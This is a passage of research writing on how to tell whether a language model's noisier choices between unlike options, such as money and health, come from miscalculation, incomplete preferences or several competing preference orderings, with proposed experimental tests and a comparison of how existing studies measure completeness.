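Suppose the tests show that, at the same utility gap, a language model's choices between money and health are noisier than its choices between two sums of money, and that giving each option its own variance does not remove the difference. This could be because the model has incomplete preferences, with no settled view of how much health a given sum of money is worth. But a model with one settled view, or with several, could produce the same pattern.

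### Three explanations of the extra noise

The model that picks a stranger's week of health over $1,000 in 580 of 1,000 repetitions may have complete preferences, value the week at slightly more than $1,000, and be bad at converting health into dollars. To choose between $900 and $1,000, it only has to compare two numbers. To choose between $1,000 and a week of health, it has to estimate what the week is worth, and its estimate may change from one attempt to the next. The best support for this view is Tversky and Russo's experiment with rectangles, where the correct ranking was complete but people still made more mistakes when the shapes differed. If language models work similarly, the 420 choices of $1,000 were errors, and more careful calculation should make them rarer.

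A model with incomplete preferences makes no error by picking either option. The mathematician Robert Aumann dropped the completeness assumption from standard utility theory in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed his approach in 2004. They describe an agent by a set of utility functions, $U$, instead of a single one. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, state the rule,

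$$x \succsim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E[u(x)] \ge E[u(y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $x \succsim y$ means that the agent finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, and $E$ is the average over any uncertain outcomes. If the functions disagree about $x$ and $y$, the agent cannot rank them. If $U$ contains only one function, preferences are complete. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers two interpretations of the set: the functions may stand for tastes the agent is unsure it will have, or for several agents who make up one decision maker and must be unanimous.

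This account explains why noise would rise with dissimilarity. Every function in $U$ ranks $1,000 above $900, so the model always takes the larger sum. But some functions rank a week of health above $1,000 and others rank it below, so the model has no preference between the two. When forced to choose, it picks arbitrarily.

The model could also have several complete orderings and use one for each answer, as Chawla and colleagues propose. They argue that developers train language models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many annotators who may also disagree. Nearly all of these people prefer more money to less, but they differ on how to trade money against health. A model that imitates one of them at a time would be consistent within each category and inconsistent across categories, even though each answer would be correct by the ordering behind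 it. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had such orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

### Why choice probabilities cannot settle it

A small example shows that all three explanations can produce the same choices. Let $w$ be the value of one unit of health in units of money.

- A model with complete preferences values health at exactly $w = 1$, but its estimate on each attempt is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2.
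- A model with incomplete preferences has a utility function for every $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2. When they disagree, it picks one of the functions at random and follows it.
- A model with several orderings draws a new $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2 for each answer and has a complete ranking while it answers.

If each of them is offered 10 units of money or 9 units of health, each chooses health when $w$ is above 10/9, or about 1.11, so all three choose money 78 percent of the time. All three always choose 10 units of money over 8 units of health or 9 units of money. More repetitions or more pairs would not distinguish them. This is the same calculation as in the random-weights form of the correlated-error model, with a uniform distribution instead of a normal one.

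Karni and Safra (2016) derive the general result in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*. They suppose that a randomly selected "state of mind" governs each choice, and that each state is a member of the set that represents an incomplete preference. If the agent cannot rank two options, it chooses each one with the total probability of the states that favor that option. Under this rule, an agent with incomplete preferences and an agent with randomly changing complete preferences have identical choice probabilities.

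Adding questions with three or more options would not help either. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes random utility as drawing a fixed "choice type" from a distribution and making that type's choices. This applies to any number of options, so two agents that draw from the same distribution behave the same way on every question. Best-of-three questions can reveal how errors are correlated, but not whether they come from miscalculation, a gap in preferences or several orderings.

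Often the choices do not even determine the distribution, because different distributions over preferences can generate the same choice data, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Economists have identified a unique distribution by asking for choices between gambles and assuming that every preference in the distribution follows expected utility theory. Karni and Safra also use preferences between menus and hypothetical preferences across moods, such as preferring to hear Beethoven's Ninth when cheerful over Mozart's Requiem when depressed. These additions would show how often each ordering occurs, but not why the model switches between them.

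Even a Thurstonian model with equal, independent errors allows more than one interpretation. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask when an agent with fixed preferences could have produced a given set of choice probabilities. They show that additive random utility models, which include Thurstone's, are compatible with an agent that randomizes only where it has no strict preference. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, these models are also compatible with an agent that has complete preferences and occasionally tries a worse option.

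Ok and Tserenjigmid's criterion for a lack of strict preference is whether the agent ever picks the other option. This is of little use with normally distributed errors, which always give both options some chance of being picked. A 99 to 1 split then counts as a lack of strict preference, just like an even split. They find it more plausible that an agent who picks $x$ over $y$ 99 percent of the time prefers $x$ and sometimes makes a mistake, and they treat the criterion only as a necessary condition.

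But the equivalence holds only if the agent with incomplete preferences makes its arbitrary pick by following a random member of $U$. It could instead flip a coin or always take the first option. A coin flip gives different choice probabilities, and slightly improving one option can reveal the difference.

### Small improvements

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes someone who has no preference between A and B, prefers a slightly better A+ to A and a slightly better B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". It has the same structure as the four-option block described earlier, where the researcher improves $a'$ to $a$ and $b'$ to $b$.

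Ok and Tserenjigmid similarly define two options as indifferent only if they compare in the same way with every third option. If $x$ splits evenly with both $y$ and $z$ but $y$ always beats $z$, then $x$ cannot be indifferent to both, and they conclude that the agent is probably unable to compare $x$ with either. No Thurstonian model can reproduce this pattern, because an even split means equal mean utilities, so $y$ and $z$ would have equal mean utilities too.

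To run the test on a language model, the researcher first finds a money option and a health option that the model picks equally often, then improves the money option until the model picks it over the original 90 percent of the time. This improvement has a z-value of 1.28 within the category. If the noise is 3.2 times as large across categories, as in the invented block, the improvement shifts the cross-category z-value by 1.28/3.2 = 0.40, and the model should pick the improved money option over the health option 66 percent of the time. If the model instead flips a coin whenever it can't rank two options, it should still pick the improved money option 50 percent of the time.

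With about 160 independent repetitions of each version, the researcher has an 80 percent chance of detecting a move from 50 to 66 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. But if both versions split exactly evenly in 160 repetitions, the 95 percent interval still includes an increase to 61 percent, which noise about 4.6 times as large as within a category would produce. So the researcher cannot distinguish a coin flip from very large noise by testing a single small improvement.

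A series of larger improvements can test for incomplete preferences. Each step in the table below improves the money option enough that the model would choose it over the previous version 90 percent of the time. The last column assumes that the model is equally likely to choose either option until the total improvement exceeds three and a half steps.

| Steps of improvement | No extra noise | Noise 3.2 times as large | Coin flip within a gap |
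|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 95% | 100% |

Large noise makes the curve rise gradually, while choosing by coin flip gives a flat stretch followed by a jump. Real data may fall in between, for example if the edges of the gap vary between attempts.

In the invented block, improving $a'$ to $a$ shifts its choice share against $b$ by about five standard errors with 500 repetitions per pair, which rules out a coin flip. An analysis that finds a definite amount of extra cross-category noise has also found that improvements change the cross-category choices. This is evidence against a pure coin flip, but it is compatible with all three models in the example with $w$. In all three, 10 units of money are chosen half the time over 10 units of health, and raising the money to 10.5 units would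 increase its share to 62.5 percent.

Position effects can also make choices look like coin flips. Suppose two options are equally good, but being listed first adds 2 to an option's z-value. Improving one option by 0.40 then raises its average choice rate over the two orders from 50 percent to only 52 percent. This is another reason to convert the choice rate in each order to a z-value before averaging.

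### The car and the $3,000

Mazeika and colleagues report what looks like a small-improvement test. They asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive a car or $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000.

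The answers fit both indifference and a gap in preferences. GPT-4o would give exactly the same answers if it had no definite value for the car and only ranked it above $1,000 and below $10,000. The two changes in the sum were too large to distinguish indifference from a gap, because even an agent with a wide gap has a clear preference once the money is far outside it.

Offering $3,100 would be a better test. If GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, indifference at a single price would no longer explain its answers. The researcher could then test higher and lower prices to find the range over which its choice depends on the order.

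However, a wide range would not prove a gap. GPT-4o may value the car at $3,000 and also have a fixed push toward the letter "A" that is stronger than the appeal of an extra $1,000. Next-token probabilities could again help distinguish the two explanations. With a fixed push, the log-odds of choosing the money should rise in both orders as soon as the sum rises to $3,100. If GPT-4o instead answers "A" whenever it has no preference, the log-odds should hardly change until the sum leaves the range.

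Running the same test within a category would also help, for example by offering the car against slightly better and slightly worse cars. If GPT-4o always picked the better car, the push toward "A" would have to be weak for cars, and the range of prices at which the model was undecided would more likely come from comparing a car with money. A study would need many such pairs of outcomes, since one pair is only an illustration.

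### Offering "neither is better"

A forced choice hides any gap in a model's preferences, but we could instead let the model report one. Nielsen and Rigotti gave people this option in a study where 639 participants compared pairs of gambles. Each gamble's payoff depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them.

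To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that a program would learn their tastes from their answers and use what it learned to choose a gamble for them. The program ignored every question that a participant answered with "I don't know". This gave participants a reason to answer that way when choosing an option would misrepresent their tastes.

Thirty-nine percent of participants reported at least one pair they could not rank, but only in about 3 percent of comparisons. They tended to do this when the gambles were far apart, as the dissimilarity hypothesis would predict, and they took longest to answer these questions. Participants used the "exactly the same" answer differently, and nearly all gave it when a gamble was paired with itself.

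The same people also answered the questions without the extra options. Their forced choices violated transitivity far more often, and pairs they had called incomparable or equal accounted for about a third of those violations. About 95 percent of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. The questions with the most reversals were the ones that other participants most often said they could not rank. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign of preference gaps that people are unaware of or do not report, but note that errors or changing tastes could also cause some reversals.

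A researcher could offer a language model the same four answers and compare the results with its forced choices. If the model has incomplete preferences, it should answer that it can't rank the options, mostly for cross-category pairs on which its forced choices split, and it should still give that answer after one option is slightly improved. If each answer follows one complete ordering, the model should usually name a winner without any sign of difficulty, and the winner should differ between attempts. A model that miscalculates might also name a winner, or might answer "equally good" when its estimates are close.

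A model that labels two options equally good may not be indifferent between them. Suppose it gives that label to a week of health and $1,000, and it prefers $1,100 to $1,000. If it were indifferent between the week and $1,000, it would also prefer $1,100 to the week. If it labels those two equally good as well, then "equally good" does not mean indifference.

Language models may avoid choosing for reasons unrelated to the options. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B $20 or $30 and allowed the answer "Indifferent". The model reasoned that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. When a prompt told it to act angry, it answered "Indifferent" to the same question. A study should therefore include pairs where one option is plainly better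 and pairs of identical options. If a model often declines to rank $20 and $30, its answers about money and health are weak evidence about whether its preferences are incomplete.

Offering the extra answer can also bias a model toward it. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models a partial list of someone's preferences and asked about pairs that the list might not rank. Including "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer choice helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize such pairs, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the list did rank the pair.

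Another way to test whether the extra noise comes from miscalculation is to let the model reason more, or to give it facts about what a week of illness is like. Nielsen and Rigotti ran a comparable test on people by repeating their experiment with gambles whose probabilities they stated outright. The same share of participants reported a pair they could not rank, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of these gaps in preferences to unsettled tastes rather than uncertainty about the facts. If the model's noise across categories fell to the level within categories, miscalculation would become the more likely explanation. But the model could also use the extra reasoning to settle on a convenient rule, so the result would only be suggestive.

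### Several choices in one conversation

If a model follows one ordering for a whole conversation, its answers within that conversation should be consistent with each other, even when answers from different conversations are not. Suppose each pairing of money, health and the rescue of an animal splits evenly in separate calls, and the researcher then asks about all three pairs in one conversation. If the model flips a coin or calculates afresh for each question, the answers will form a cycle in a quarter of conversations. If one ordering governs all three answers, there will be no cycles. Twenty conversations would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because with independent answers the chance of seeing no cycle in 20 conversations is only 0.3 percent.

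However, the model can see its earlier answers, and a tendency toward consistency could remove the cycles even if no ordering lies behind them.

To reduce this problem, the researcher can use questions with no options in common. For example, the first question could offer a week of health or $1,000, and the second a year of health or $50,000, with each pair tuned so that the model picks each option half the time in separate calls. Any combination of answers is logically consistent. If the model drew one exchange rate between health and money at the start of a conversation, it should tend to pick health both times or money both times. Independent answers would match in half of conversations, with a standard error of 5 percentage points for 100 conversations.

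When a language model answers with a single letter, its next answer depends only on the text so far, and that letter is the only trace of its earlier choice. The model has no hidden mood that lasts through the conversation, so the test can only show how the first letter influences the second answer. A researcher can save effort by writing the first answer into the conversation, choosing health in half of the runs and money in the other half, and measuring how the second answer changes. A letter supplied by the researcher has the same effect as one the model wrote, because the text is identical.

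With visible reasoning, the model could write down an exchange rate and reuse it, so the test would show whether it sticks to a rate that differs between conversations. Either way, consistent answers would mean that the model shows a fairly coherent set of preferences within each conversation, although another user may see a different set. Chawla and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason not to average over a model's answers. Their mixture model draws a new preference ordering for each comparison, so it leaves open whether an ordering lasts longer than one answer.

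If the answers are inconsistent with one another, the model is unlikely to be using a single ordering for a whole conversation. It could still be using a new ordering for each answer, but that would be hard to distinguish from an arbitrary pick that follows a random member of $U$.

### How studies have scored completeness in language models

Several studies examine whether language models have complete preferences, but they define completeness so differently that the same answers could pass one test and fail another.

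Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and interpret the more lopsided choices of larger models as "a form of emerging completeness". They add that this alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent. The proxy also penalizes indifference, which completeness allows, so an agent that regarded many outcomes as exactly equal would score low despite having complete preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences would still score high if it always resolved them in favor of money.

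Tak and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two options in different orders. One question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. They counted a violation of completeness if the model's choice changed between the two orders or if it called the options incomparable. Models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. But ordinary choice variability could also produce a low score. If a model picks one option 70 percent of the time regardless of order, its two answers will disagree 42 percent of the time.

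Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, define completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted labels, so a model that answered "A" or "B" at random would get a perfect score. They gave twelve models choices between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models scored at or near the maximum on transitivity, on preferring plainly better investments and on responding smoothly to gradual changes. They scored lowest on keeping an option's appeal the same when it was relabeled or moved, and on keeping the strength of preference between two options the same when a clearly worse third was added. These results suggest a fairly stable ranking of investments, but the study provides no evidence about choices between unlike options because all of the options were investments.

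When offered the car or $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, Tak and colleagues would count it as a violation of completeness, and Buchanan and Foster would count it as full compliance. None of the three measures uses small improvements, which could show whether there is a gap.

Hosseini and colleagues instead tested whether models notice when the preferences stated in a prompt do not settle a comparison. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to a date. This ranking does not determine whether they would rather have the apple and the date or the banana and the cherry. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight model almost never recognized this when comparing such bundles. They nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and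 the other held 20. They rarely mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

The experiment used someone else's preferences, so it doesn't measure gaps in the models' own. But it shows that a model may fill a gap with a fixed rule, almost every time and without saying so. A model that did the same with its own preferences would make very consistent choices, and no analysis of choice noise would find the gap.

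### If noise does not rise with dissimilarity

Suppose instead that choices between money and health are no noisier than choices within each category, once the researcher has allowed for the utility gaps. An improvement that wins 90 percent of the time within a category would then also move an even choice between money and health to about 90 percent. This would rule out coin flips between the two categories, as well as a mixture in which the model puts all money above all health on some attempts and below it on others. In the example with $w$, the range of possible exchange rates would have to be very narrow, whatever the reason for it.

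It would be good evidence that one utility scale describes the model's choices between the tested categories. But it would not show that the model's preferences are complete, because the model could be following a fixed rule where it has no preference. For instance, it could always convert health into money using the same memorized figure. It would then choose as an agent that believed in the figure would, so no forced choice could distinguish the two. Only adding an option such as "neither is better" might reveal the difference, if the model recognized that it had no preference.

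A finding of no extra noise across categories would also rule out only effects large enough for the study to detect, and only for the categories it used. For example, if the 95 percent interval for the ratio of cross-category to within-category noise ran from 0.9 to 1.3, the data would still allow a modest effect. Money and health may be an easy case, because people often exchange one for the other and have written a great deal about their relative value. A model could be consistent there and much noisier between options that people have rarely had to compare, such as the survival of a species and the legal recognition of AI systems.
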